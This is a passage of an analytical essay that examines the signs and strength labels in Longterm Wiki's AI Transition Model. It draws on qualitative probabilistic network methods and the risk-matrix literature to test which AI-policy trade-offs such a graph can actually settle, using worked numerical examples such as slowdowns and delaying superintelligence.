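This result makes a mistake elsewhere easy to miss. Longterm Wiki describes trajectory as "the quality and character of the post-transition future", and its master graph has an "increases" arrow from AI takeover to trajectory. Read literally, the arrow means that an AI takeover makes the future better. A more sensible reading, found in the wiki's text on takeover, is that a takeover *shapes* the character of the world that follows. Whoever or whatever assigned the sign probably meant "affects". No sign could be correct for "character", because it has no higher or lower values, and the sign for "quality" should almost certainly be "decreases".

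Correcting only the takeover arrow makes no difference. The next table combines the paths through takeover and lock-in for a factor that increases both scenarios.

| Takeover → trajectory | Lock-in → trajectory | Effect of the factor on trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Increases (as drawn) | Mixed (as drawn) | + ⊕ ? = ? |
| Decreases | Mixed (as drawn) | − ⊕ ? = ? |
| Increases (as drawn) | Decreases | + ⊕ − = ? |
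| Decreases | Decreases | − ⊕ − = − |

With both changes, five of the seven root factors get a definite effect on trajectory. AI ownership is not one of them, because its own arrow to takeover is still mixed.

Changing two of the 25 arrows therefore takes the graph from no definite answers about the long-term future to five. Reversing the takeover sign is easy to defend. Marking lock-in as harmful is harder to defend, and the wiki supports both sides. It classes lock-in as a "degradation scenario", and the model includes it as the main threat among systemic risks. Yet the same wiki entry describes lock-in as "not inherently negative" and lists a positive and a negative form.

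A better repair might be to split the node into harmful lock-in and beneficial lock-in. The wiki's existing division into lock-in of values, power and beliefs doesn't help, because each of the three can be good or bad. Harmful lock-in would have a minus arrow to the quality of the future, and beneficial lock-in a plus arrow. Civilizational competence would presumably make harmful lock-in less likely and beneficial lock-in more likely, so both of its paths would be positive. Capabilities might well make both kinds more likely, since powerful AI could help any government or ideology entrench itself. Their paths would then conflict, and their effect would remain "?". This "?" would be more informative than the present one, because it would come from a real disagreement about what capable AI would be used to preserve.

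The wiki names only AI ownership and civilizational competence as primary drivers of lock-in, but the master graph has five other arrows into it. Without those five, misalignment potential would reach trajectory without passing through lock-in, and someone would probably have noticed that the path through takeover has the wrong sign. The extra arrows hide this mistake by making net signs ambiguous ("?").

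### Three interventions

The graph has no nodes for laws, research programmes or anything else a person could decide to do, so we have to add each intervention as a new node. We invented the three interventions below, and the calculations use the master graph as drawn.

| Intervention | Changes to root factors | Effect on existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Pure alignment research | Lowers misalignment potential | − ⊗ + = − |
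| A training method that makes AI both more obedient and more useful | Lowers misalignment potential, raises capabilities | (− ⊗ +) ⊕ (+ ⊗ +) = ? |
| An abrupt slowdown of AI development | Lowers capabilities, raises turbulence | (− ⊗ +) ⊕ (+ ⊗ +) = ? |

Only pure alignment research has a definite effect, and that conclusion mostly restates the modeller's assumptions. Misalignment potential is defined as the risk that AI systems pursue the wrong goals, and the graph has positive arrows from it to takeover and from takeover to catastrophe. Anyone who accepts those arrows already believes that less misalignment potential means less risk. People disagree about whether a research programme would lower misalignment potential and whether it would change anything else, but the modeller has to assume answers to both questions before calculating the effect.

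The training method is closer to what AI developers do. A technique that teaches a model to follow instructions tends to make the model more valuable to its users, which can speed up investment and further progress. Every sign in the graph is consistent with the method either lowering or raising the risk of takeover, depending on the sizes of its effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takes over if and only if it is both able to and misaligned, with independent probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20. The risk of takeover is then 0.020. If the method cuts the chance of misalignment to 0.16 and raises the chance of sufficient ability to 0.11, the risk falls to 0.0176. If it makes the same cut in misalignment but raises the chance of sufficient ability to 0.14, the risk rises to 0.0224.

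This example also contains a synergy that the master graph omits. When takeover requires both ability and misalignment, each matters more as the other increases. If the graph included a positive synergy between capabilities and misalignment potential, we could also conclude that alignment research prevents more takeover risk as AI becomes more capable. We still couldn't conclude whether to use the training method.

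The signs don't settle whether a slowdown lowers the risk, because it could also increase turbulence. A sudden halt might bankrupt companies and set governments against each other, and the graph has a plus from turbulence to takeover. The signs do allow a comparison between two kinds of slowdown. If a gradual slowdown and an abrupt one hold back capabilities equally, differ in nothing else that affects the risk, and the gradual one causes less turbulence, then the abrupt one is a dominated option with respect to existential catastrophe. The same reasoning favours the training method that raises capabilities least, among methods that reduce misalignment potential equally. It ignores the benefits of capable AI, which would have to be assessed using a different outcome.

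The effect on existential catastrophe is definite for only 62 of the 2,186 possible combinations of changes to the seven root factors. Each factor can go up, go down or stay the same, and the total excludes the case in which nothing changes. The effect is definite only if ownership and uses stay the same and the changes to the other five factors all push the risk in the same direction. Of the 62 combinations, 31 definitely do not raise the risk and 31 definitely do not lower it. The other 2,124, or 97 percent, are ambiguous. Real proposals are not a random sample of these combinations, since people usually design a policy to push in a helpful direction. But most policies large enough to matter would also change who owns AI or how people use it, and either change is enough to produce a "?". If we add the mixed arrow from lock-in to existential catastrophe, no combination has a definite effect.

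For long-term trajectory it is already zero, so even pure alignment research has an ambiguous effect there.

### How the arrows got their signs

Some of these problems come from the rules for making the wiki's diagrams. Arrows are marked "increases" by default, and the sample diagram in Longterm Wiki's *AI Transition Model Style Guide* has an arrow with a start, an end and a strength, but no sign. A reader of the master graph therefore cannot tell which of the 18 "increases" signs reflect a judgement about direction and which are defaults. The sign on the arrow from takeover to trajectory looks like a default.

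The rules also define "increases" as a positive correlation, which is weaker than the causal claim needed to predict an intervention's effects. Rapid AI progress could cause both turbulence and a higher risk of takeover, so the two would be correlated even if turbulence did not cause takeover. The plus from turbulence to takeover would then be correct under the wiki's definition but wrong for predicting the effect of the slowdown, which creates turbulence while slowing progress. Without that arrow, and if turbulence had no other route to existential catastrophe, the slowdown would have a definite minus instead of a "?".

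Another rule removes feedback loops. This makes the graph acyclic, as the sign rules require, but someone has to choose which arrow to drop. Competent institutions probably reduce turbulence, and turbulence may make institutions more competent, as when a frightening accident leads to better laws. An acyclic graph can contain at most one of these arrows. If it has the arrow from competence to turbulence, competence gets another path that lowers the risk of catastrophe (− ⊗ + = −) and keeps its definite sign. If it has the arrow from turbulence to competence, turbulence gets a path that lowers the risk (+ ⊗ − = −) alongside those that raise it, so its sign becomes ambiguous. The master graph treats both as root factors, so it has neither arrow and both have definite signs.

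The style guide also includes a prompt for an AI agent that adds diagrams to the wiki. The prompt has the agent enter critical questions as nodes with a mixed effect. Such a node distorts the other signs little, because no arrows lead into it and so no other factor's path passes through it, but it puts the uncertainty in the wrong place. For example, whether researchers will be able to read an AI's goals from its internal workings would change how much good a safety inspection does. An arrow from that question to the risk does not record this dependence, which belongs on the arrow from inspections to risk, as a synergy or a context-specific sign.

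The guide's quality criteria would not catch a wrong sign, and none of them concerns the direction of an arrow. Longterm Wiki requires a justification for every rating, a diagram with at least five nodes for every factor, and a link from every entry to another. These requirements encourage contributors to add nodes and arrows, but do not reward a considered decision that one factor does not affect another. The guide also lists five top-level factors where the master graph has seven, and the two lists share only the names AI capabilities and transition turbulence, so a contributor who followed the guide closely would have worked on a somewhat different model.

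### A map for discussion

One could reply that the model was never meant for such calculations. Its creator presented it as a simple, high-level diagram and an early draft, said that the lines between the nodes needed more work, and hoped it might help clarify concepts that people in the field use loosely. When a reader objected that governance appeared only as a subcomponent, although it could arguably control everything at the top, the creator answered that the diagram was meant to be broad and elegant and did not indicate which nodes matter most.

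This defence is fair, and it answers the complaint that the graph fails to rank policies. It also fits the findings above, since working through the signs turned up two factors without an order, a missing arrow that the wiki's own text calls for, and an outcome that combines quality with character, all of which are worth discussing. Two people who disagree about slowing down AI could use the graph to find out that they agree about capabilities but disagree about turbulence.

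The defence is weaker for the signs, since a diagram that only organised topics wouldn't need them. A person who sees an "increases" arrow from AI takeover to the quality of the future will read it as "affects" and won't be misled. Software that computes with the signs will treat takeover as improving the future, and the wiki's creator did suggest exploring the wiki by having a language model search and summarise it.

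## What weak, medium and strong labels can settle

Strength labels can often settle trade-offs that the sign tables leave ambiguous, but only if the labels have a common meaning across the graph. For example, a modeller who has labelled the helpful arrow "strong" and the harmful one "weak" may be able to conclude that the action helps. In *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (2013, first published in 1999), Renooij and van der Gaag worked out when this conclusion is valid.

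### One cut-off for the whole graph

Their enhanced networks contain yes/no factors and two strengths, separated by a cut-off δ between 0 and 1. As before, let x be any combination of values of *b*'s other direct causes. Then *a* has a strong positive influence on *b* if

Pr(b | a, x) − Pr(b | not a, x) ≥ δ for every x.

The influence is weak if this difference lies between 0 and δ for every x. Negative influences work the same way with the sign reversed.

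The same δ applies to every arrow, so any strong arrow in the graph is at least as strong as any weak one. This makes the labels hard for an expert to assign, because labeling the arrow from inspections to accidents "strong" and the arrow from export rules to the spread of computer chips "weak" means comparing two effects that have little to do with each other.

Some arrows also fit neither label. If inspections cut the chance of an accident by 0.2 at small companies and by 0.5 at large ones, the effect is neither strong nor weak at a cut-off of 0.3. The modeller can move the cut-off, but that may change the labels of other arrows. A cut-off of 1 gives every arrow a label, but practically all of them are then weak, so the labels no longer separate large effects from small ones.

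Experts can sort the arrows into strong and weak directly, without giving δ a number, as Renooij and van der Gaag (2006) suggest in *Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Resolving Trade-offs*. The results below then hold as long as some value of δ would separate the two groups.

### Strength along a chain

Effects multiply along a chain of yes/no factors, so two strong arrows, each with an effect of at least δ, have a combined effect of at least δ². Because δ is below 1, δ² is smaller than δ, and the chain may have less effect than a single weak arrow. Two weak arrows have a combined effect of at most δ². A strong arrow followed by a weak one has a combined effect of at most δ, since the strong arrow's effect could be as large as 1.

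| Path | Size of effect | With δ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| One strong arrow | At least δ | At least 0.30 |
| One weak arrow | At most δ | At most 0.30 |
| Two strong arrows | At least δ² | At least 0.09 |
| One strong and one weak arrow | At most δ | At most 0.30 |
| Two weak arrows | At most δ² | At most 0.09 |
| Three strong arrows | At least δ³ | At least 0.027 |

A path therefore counts as strong only if all its arrows are strong, and its guaranteed minimum size shrinks with every arrow. A path with any weak arrow counts as weak, and its maximum size depends on how many weak arrows it has. Renooij and van der Gaag track these powers of δ by attaching a number to each sign.

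Suppose a strong path and a weak path have opposite signs. If the strong path has i arrows, its strength is at least δⁱ. If the weak path has j weak arrows, its strength is at most δʲ. The strong path is therefore guaranteed to at least match the weak one if i is no greater than j. For example, a single strong arrow at least matches any one opposing weak path. Two strong arrows in a row at least match a path with two weak arrows, but may be weaker than a path with only one.

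A weak harmful arrow can outweigh two strong helpful ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rule requiring companies to report flaws in their AI systems raises a company's chance of finding a serious flaw by 0.4. Finding the flaw cuts the chance of an accident by 0.4, so this path lowers it by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But the paperwork also takes engineers away from other safety work, which directly raises the chance of an accident by 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.30 between weak and strong, the two helpful arrows are strong and the harmful one is weak, yet overall the rule raises the chance of an accident by 0.09. If the helpful arrows had effects of 0.8 each, the labels would be the same, but the rule would lower the chance by 0.39.

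Several weak paths can also together outweigh a strong arrow. For example, two weak arrows of 0.25 each outweigh an opposing strong arrow of 0.35, so the enhanced tables return "?" for this combination.

The order in which signs are added also matters. Suppose there is a strong plus, a weak plus and a weak minus, each on a single arrow. Adding the two pluses first gives a strong plus, and the total stays positive when the weak minus is added. Adding the two weak signs first gives "?", and the total stays "?" when the strong plus is added. Both answers are correct, but the second is less informative. Renooij and van der Gaag suggest adding all the positive signs and all the negative signs separately before combining the two totals.

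### The antibiotics again

For the antibiotics example, where the plain sign tables gave "?", Renooij and van der Gaag use a cut-off of 0.30, which gives the following labels.

| Arrow | Size of effect | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics → typhoid | 0.34 | Strong, decreases |
| Typhoid → diarrhoea | 0.79 to 0.80 | Strong, increases |
| Antibiotics → disturbed bacteria | 0.05 | Weak, increases |
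| Disturbed bacteria → diarrhoea | 0.14 to 0.15 | Weak, increases |

The path through typhoid has two strong arrows, so it lowers the chance of diarrhoea by at least 0.09. The path through the bacteria has two weak arrows, so it raises the chance by at most 0.09. The net effect is therefore negative, but its strength is unknown. The actual decrease is about 0.27 and the actual increase is less than 0.01, so the labels give the right sign but almost no information about how much larger the decrease is.

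The answer also depends on the cut-off, δ, which must lie between 0.15 and 0.34 to resolve this trade-off. If δ were 0.50, the arrow from antibiotics to typhoid would become weak, and two opposing weak paths give "?". If δ were 0.10, the arrow from disturbed bacteria to diarrhoea would become strong. The harmful path would then have only one weak arrow, and a path of two strong arrows is not certain to outweigh it. Renooij and van der Gaag knew the probabilities and could choose a value in the right range, but an expert who sorts arrows by intuition might use a cut-off outside it and get no answer.

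### What labels do for the three-node example

In the three-node example, governance had a strong direct arrow to catastrophe, but its overall effect was ambiguous because of the weak mixed arrow from concentrated ownership to catastrophe. The enhanced tables also give "?", because Renooij and van der Gaag assign no strength to an ambiguous sign.

*Complexity Results for Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Kwisthout and Tel, 2008) does better with a slightly richer notation, which treats each label as an interval of possible effects. Suppose "weak, mixed" means an effect of at most 0.30 in either direction. The arrow from governance to ownership is positive and cannot exceed 1, so the effect along the path through ownership lies between −0.30 and +0.30. The direct arrow lies between −1 and −0.30. Their sum is never above zero, so governance does not raise the risk.

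I think the best case for strength labels is that a modeller who does not know the direction of a side effect may still know that it is small, which can be enough to reach a conclusion about the intervention. This requires "strong" and "weak" to refer to the same cut-off. "Weak" must also limit the size of the effect in both directions, which is more than most people mean when they write "weak" next to "mixed".

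Kwisthout and Tel prove that calculating with intervals is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph. They also show that converting each result back into a label loses information. With a cut-off of 0.30, a strong plus combined with an unknown effect gives an interval from −0.70 to 1. No label covers exactly that range, so the result becomes "?", which covers everything from −1 to 1.

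### The labels in the AI Transition Model

All of this applies to the AI Transition Model only if its labels describe the size of effects. The model's style guide defines "strong" as direct and well established, and "weak" as minor or speculative. Both definitions combine two separate things, the size of an effect and the evidence for it. A small effect that many studies have confirmed is well established but minor. A new kind of AI system that might multiply the risk of takeover tenfold is speculative, but its effect would be large.

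Suppose a policy has a well-established effect that lowers the chance of takeover by 0.01 and a speculative one that raises it by 0.20. An author who followed the guide could label the first arrow "strong" and the second "weak". Anyone who then assumed that the net effect has the same sign as the strong arrow would be wrong. The graph would need separate labels for size and confidence to avoid this.

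The guide also recommends varying the strengths to give the diagram a visual hierarchy. This helps people read the diagram, but an arrow's label may then depend on how many neighbouring arrows are already strong. If every effect in a diagram were large, someone following the advice would still have to label some of them weak or medium.

The model has a separate set of scores from 0 to 100, with weak effects at 25–45, medium ones at 45–70 and strong ones at 75–90. These ranges at least put the labels in the expected order. If the scores are proportional to effect size, a strong effect is between 1.07 and 2 times as large as a medium one (75/70 and 90/45), and at most 3.6 times as large as a weak one (90/25). Two weak effects can add up to 90, the highest score for a strong effect, so here too they could outweigh a strong one. The strong and medium ranges are also too close together to settle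 many trade-offs between strong and medium effects.

### A trade-off worked with the model's scores

A measure might lower misalignment potential by one unit and raise transition turbulence by r units. For example, a law that gives every AI developer a month to adopt a safer training method could make AI systems more reliable but also disrupt the industry. Both factors affect the risks of AI takeover and of human-caused catastrophe, and the signs leave the net effect ambiguous.

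To get an answer from the scores, we have to assume that they can be added. That is, a one-unit change in a factor changes the risk of each scenario in proportion to its score, and the contributions of different factors simply sum. Nothing in the signs or labels justifies this. Write m₁ and m₂ for the scores of misalignment potential on takeover and on human-caused catastrophe, and t₁ and t₂ for those of turbulence. If human-caused catastrophe gets w times the weight of takeover, the measure lowers the total risk when

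r < (m₁ + w × m₂) / (t₁ + w × t₂).

With the model's scores, the limit is 1.15 if the weights are equal (w = 1) and 0.94 if human-caused catastrophe counts double (w = 2).

| Turbulence added per unit of misalignment removed | Equal weights | Human-caused catastrophe counts double |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | Risk falls | Risk falls |
| r = 1.0 | Risk falls | Risk rises |
| r = 1.2 | Risk rises | Risk rises |

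At r = 1 the answer reverses, although every sign, label and score is the same in both columns. The limit moves because misalignment potential, relative to turbulence, scores higher for takeover than for human-caused catastrophe. At r = 1, the answer changes when human-caused catastrophe gets slightly more than 1.5 times the weight of takeover. People who study AI risk disagree by far more than that about the relative danger of the two.

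The value of r is an even bigger problem. Neither misalignment nor turbulence has a natural unit, so nobody can observe that a law added 0.9 units of turbulence for each unit of misalignment it removed. If one analyst's unit of turbulence is half the size of another's, the first will get an r of 1.8 for the same law where the second gets 0.9. The limit would have to double too, but the scores do not change because they aren't tied to any unit. The calculation is still useful for showing what people would have to agree on, but a decimal like 1.15 makes it look more precise than it is.

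### Why ordered labels cannot be added

Weak, medium and strong form an ordinal scale, and numbering them 1, 2 and 3 does not change that. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes such numbers as "just placeholders for the class labels". The paper uses a classification of scales by the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens. On an ordinal scale, such as school grades, only the order of the values has meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature, the differences between values also have meaning. On a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, one value can also be twice another.

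Suppose one policy has two medium benefits and another has one strong and one weak benefit. The numbers we assign to the labels determine which policy has the larger total. All three sets of numbers below rank strong above medium and medium above weak.

| Numbers for weak, medium, strong | Two medium benefits | One strong and one weak benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 9 | 6 | 10 |
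| 1, 5, 6 | 10 | 7 |

Averages have the same problem, since here they are just half of each total.

Some comparisons hold whatever numbers we assign to the labels. One strong and one medium benefit are worth at least as much as two medium ones, because each benefit in the first pair is at least as large as its counterpart in the second. The labels alone can settle little beyond cases like this, where one option dominates another. Even this comparison assumes that the benefits add up, which they may not. If two audits each catch the same 60 percent of dangerous AI models, the second adds nothing to the first. A weaker test that catches a different 30 percent would be a better addition. Cox (2009) argues more generally in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that funding measures from the top of a ranked list can conflict with choosing the best set when their benefits are uncertain and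 correlated.

### Evidence from risk matrices

Risk managers have used risk matrices to calculate with ordered labels for decades. A risk matrix is a table with one axis for how likely or frequent a hazard is and another for how severe it would be. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high, often shown in green, yellow or red. If risk is probability times severity, the matrix multiplies two labels, much as we would to find the strength of a chain of two labelled arrows, so its errors are relevant to strength labels too.

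Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency class, but a single ounce counts as negligible, so the matrix rates the first leak medium and the second high. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The shared frequency label hides the fact that the first leak happens 840 times as often.

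Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that such errors are built into risk matrices. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Cox concludes that the ratings are no basis for allocating money among ways of reducing risk.

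Geometry explains much of this. On a chart of probability against severity, hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, which cuts across the horizontal and vertical borders between cells. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that if every red risk must be larger than every green one, no red cell can share an edge with a green cell. The equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would leave some green points above it and some red points below it. Two further conditions, on gradual change between colours and consistent colouring, leave only one pattern for a three-by-three matrix in three colours, with the lowest row and leftmost column green, the top right cell red and the other cells yellow.

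Even that pattern ranks some pairs of hazards in the wrong order. If both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds, a hazard with probability 0.30 and severity 0.95 is green, with a risk of 0.285, while one with probability 0.35 and severity 0.35 is yellow, with a risk of about 0.12. The pattern is particularly awkward for existential risk because it puts every improbable hazard in the lowest class, however severe.

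Ratings can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains an example from Cox with two classes on each axis. Suppose that the classes divide at 0.5 and that each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.10 gets a medium rating because it is high on one axis, but its risk (severity times frequency) is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity and frequency of 0.375 gets a low rating but has a risk of about 0.14. With these numbers, every hazard in the medium cells is a smaller risk than every hazard in the low cell.

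Something similar could happen with chains of arrows. If policies easily move some factors because little depends on them, but hardly move the factors that matter most, a strong first arrow will tend to be followed by a weak second one. I know of no data on how common this is in AI policy.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections transmitted by donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as the warning requires. The low-risk class contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did not reverse the order of low and medium risks among the actual infections. Reversals appeared only after they added hypothetical hazards that fitted the trend in the data. The dataset is small and they assigned the severity scores themselves, but the result suggests that reversals are less common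 than one might expect from the theory.

### Coarse labels for coarse knowledge

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using risk matrices, but to inform decisions rather than drive them. Strength labels have a similar defence. Someone who knows only that one effect is much bigger than another would be inventing information by writing 0.62 and 0.08, while "strong" and "weak" at least don't imply more precision than that person has.

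In *On Order of Magnitude Reasoning and Qualitative Probability*, Parsons offers a version of this idea that doesn't need one cut-off for the whole graph. The modeller compares pairs of quantities and records whether one is negligible next to the other, clearly different from it, comparable to it or close to it. Rules then derive further comparisons from these. Parsons acknowledges that calling quantities negligible more readily resolves more ambiguities but also makes it more likely that some of the answers are wrong. Used cautiously, the method will often return "?", which Parsons regards as correctly showing that no more precise answer is safe.

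I find this defence convincing for labels that rely only on comparisons people can make. It does not justify adding the labels up, which treats them as more precise than they are, or mixing size with evidence, which makes them vaguer than necessary. Renooij and van der Gaag expect experts to find the distinction between strong and weak intuitive, but to have more trouble judging strengths correctly than signs. They therefore suggest asking for strengths only in the parts of a graph where paths conflict, and allowing a different cut-off in each part, so that an expert only has to compare a few related effects. In the AI Transition Model, this would mean leaving most of the 25 arrows without strength labels and asking, for a particular law, whether the confusion it causes would add more risk than the safer training would remove.

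## Which numbers a trade-off needs and how many

Asking experts only about the arrows that conflict saves work, but someone first has to find those arrows. This can be hard even in a small graph, because a "?" passes to everything downstream, and most of the factors marked "?" have no conflict of their own.

### Finding the conflict

*Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm that narrows a graph down to the conflict and identifies what would resolve it. In an invented example, a law makes AI companies publish how they build and test their models, and we want to know whether it increases public trust in AI.

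| Arrow | Sign |
|---|---|
| Law → careful testing | Increases |
| Law → leaked methods | Increases |
| Law → compliance costs | Increases |
| Careful testing → dangerous releases | Decreases |
| Leaked methods → dangerous releases | Increases |
| Dangerous releases → accidents | Increases |
| Dangerous releases → public trust | Decreases |
| Accidents → public trust | Decreases |

The sign tables give "?" for dangerous releases, accidents and public trust. The algorithm then takes three steps:

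1. Remove every factor that is not on a path from the law to public trust. Here only compliance costs disappear.
2. Find the pivot, which is the ambiguous factor closest to the law whose sign would settle the sign of public trust. Here it is dangerous releases. If they became rarer, trust would rise both directly and because there would be fewer accidents.
3. State the comparison that would settle the sign of the pivot.

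In this case, the law increases trust if it prevents more dangerous releases through testing than it causes through leaks. Analysts only need to know which of these effects is larger, not the size of either one or how much accidents damage trust.

Every path from the law to public trust must pass through the pivot, unless public trust is itself the pivot. If openness also made people trust companies more, the law would have a direct arrow to trust, and the pivot would be trust instead of dangerous releases. Pruning would then not help, because we would have to compare gains and losses of trust along every path. Pruning doesn't help with the antibiotics graph either, because diarrhoea is both the pivot and the factor of interest.

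If a factor between the intervention and the pivot is ambiguous, the algorithm gives a separate answer for each sign it could have, and we can repeat the procedure to find the correct sign. The algorithm assumes that the graph has no mixed arrows, so any "?" must come from a conflict between paths.

The same idea applies to the abrupt slowdown in the AI Transition Model, which lowers capabilities but raises turbulence. Only six of the model's 25 arrows lie on a path from the slowdown to existential catastrophe, and none is mixed. The pivot is existential catastrophe, because some paths go through AI takeover and others through human-caused catastrophe. If the risks from these two scenarios add up, two comparisons may be enough. The slowdown lowers the total risk if the benefit of lower capabilities outweighs the harm of turbulence in both scenarios. If the benefit outweighs the harm in only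 one, we also need to know how much each scenario contributes to the total.

### Calculating only part of the graph

When a model already has all its probabilities, a computer can resolve any trade-off by calculating the exact effect. Liu and Wellman asked whether the computer could find the correct sign with less work. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, as is calculating with the intervals behind strength labels.

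The proof shows that anyone who could quickly find signs could also quickly estimate probabilities, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Take any network with a yes/no factor Y whose probability we want, and add two new factors, D and T. If Y is false, D raises the probability of T from 0 to 1. If Y is true, D lowers it from ε to 0, where ε is a number we choose. Overall, D does not lower the probability of T exactly when

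Pr(Y) ≤ 1 / (1 + ε).

If the effect of D is positive at ε = 0.25 and negative at ε = 0.5, the probability of Y must lie between 0.67 and 0.80. We can narrow this range as much as we like by asking for the sign of the effect at more values of ε. A similar construction works for probabilities below one half.

The worst case may be rare, so Liu and Wellman also designed a method that uses only the numbers it needs. It first removes irrelevant factors and tries the sign tables. If the answer is "?", it eliminates one factor by averaging over its values, works out the signs of the new arrows from the resulting probabilities, and tries the tables again.

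In the example of the law, suppose testing lowers the chance of a dangerous release by 0.10 and leaks raise it by 0.04. After the method eliminates testing and leaks, a single arrow with an effect of −0.06 runs from the law to dangerous releases. The remaining signs then show that trust rises. A full calculation would also eliminate dangerous releases and accidents.

Liu and Wellman tested the method on random networks that had ten factors before pruning. Every arrow had a definite sign, and the probabilities were random but consistent with the signs. Each row of the table covers 10,000 networks.

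| Average factors after pruning | Average arrows after pruning | Maximum values per factor | Eliminations needed, as a share of a full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 14.2 | 2 | 69.7% |
| 8.0 | 14.4 | 3 | 73.0% |
| 9.2 | 26.1 | 2 | 84.6% |
| 9.4 | 26.8 | 3 | 85.5% |

The method saved about 30 percent of the eliminations in the sparsest networks and about 15 percent in the densest. These averages leave out networks in which the effect was still ambiguous after an exact calculation. The exclusion matters only where factors could have three values, but because of it the results don't cover effects that really reverse.

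A more basic limitation is that the method must start from a full numerical model. Liu and Wellman acknowledge that this removes the main attraction of signs, which is that people can specify them without numbers. They write that if a precise model has to be available as a fallback, it seems that "one may as well use the precise model for everything". They suggest this may be the main reason qualitative methods have had little practical use.

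Their own case for signs therefore rests on saving computation, which matters little for AI risk. A computer can evaluate a graph of ten or twenty yes/no factors almost instantly, but experts could take months to find credible probabilities for it. Pruning is more useful here because it reduces the number of questions the experts have to answer.

### Mixing signs with numbers

Modellers can also put numbers on some parts of a graph and leave signs on the rest. Renooij and van der Gaag (2013) call the result a semi-qualitative network in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks*. Each factor has either a full set of probabilities or a sign on every arrow leading into it. They suggest starting with signs alone, adding probabilities to a small part of the graph at a time, and checking after each step that the model still behaves sensibly. This can reveal a missing arrow before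 modellers have spent months on the numbers.

An analyst can combine signs with known probabilities by turning both into intervals. For yes/no factors, a plus means an effect between 0 and 1, a minus means one between −1 and 0, and a "?" means one between −1 and 1. Known probabilities give a narrower interval. If a factor raises a probability from 0.4 to 0.6 in one circumstance and from 0.5 to 0.9 in another, its effect lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Intervals multiply along a chain and add across parallel paths, and the sign is settled when the final interval does not extend to both sides of zero.

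For the publication law, suppose experts can estimate the effects of testing but know only the signs for leaks.

| | Path through testing | Path through leaks | Total effect on dangerous releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Numbers for testing | −0.18 to −0.08 | 0 to 1 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| Also: the law raises the chance of a leak by at most 0.05 | −0.18 to −0.08 | 0 to 0.05 | −0.18 to −0.03 |

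The last row is enough to answer the question, even though nobody has estimated how dangerous a leak would be, because a chain's effect is never larger than that of its weakest arrow. People who want to defend a policy with few numbers should therefore look first for a weak arrow in each chain through which the policy could do harm.

Intervals can be wider than necessary, so this method sometimes returns "?" when the signs and numbers together determine the answer. *Belief Updating and Learning in Semi-Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2012) presents an exact method that searches all the probabilities that fit the available information for the smallest and largest possible effects. If even the smallest effect is positive, the sign is a plus. In the worst case the search is harder than calculating with signs alone or with a complete set of numbers, but the method easily handled random test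 networks with up to 150 factors.

### When a bound is enough

Bounds can replace exact probabilities even when some of a factor's values are hard to tell apart. Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Using Qualitative Relationships for Bounding Probability Distributions*, merge several values into one and use the signs to ensure that the resulting error has a known direction. They did this to save computation, but it can also save an expert from estimating the probability of each value.

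Suppose an AI model has an accident with probability 0.01 if it has no flaw, 0.10 if it has a minor flaw and 0.40 if it has a severe one. Inspections reduce the share of models with any flaw from 50 to 10 percent, but nobody knows how many of the flaws are severe. Without inspections, the average chance of an accident is at least 0.055, the value if every flaw is minor. With inspections it is at most 0.049, the value if every remaining flaw is severe, so inspections lower the risk. If inspections reduced the share of flawed models only to 20 percent, the upper bound would be 0.088. The two ranges would then overlap, and we would need to know more about how severe the flaws are to tell whether inspections lower the risk.

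### How much a year's delay must achieve

The same approach applies to one of the largest trade-offs in AI policy, whether to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field). Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay it until 2040. A delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe. But it also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe superintelligence might protect them from. The signs conflict, so the effect on total existential risk is "?".

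McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reduced this to a break-even comparison. A year's delay lowers the total risk if it cuts AI risk by more than the other risks run in that year. This rule is slightly too strict, because avoiding another catastrophe for a year only helps if the AI would then have turned out well. Write p₀ for the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if built now, p₁ for that chance after a year's delay, and r for the chance of some other existential catastrophe during the year. If a safe superintelligence would end all other risks, delay helps when

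p₀ − p₁ > r × (1 − p₁).

| AI risk if built now | AI risk after a year | Delay helps if other risks are below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 1.96% a year |
| 50% | 49.9% | 0.20% a year |
| 50% | 49.99% | 0.02% a year |
| 10% | 9% | 1.10% a year |

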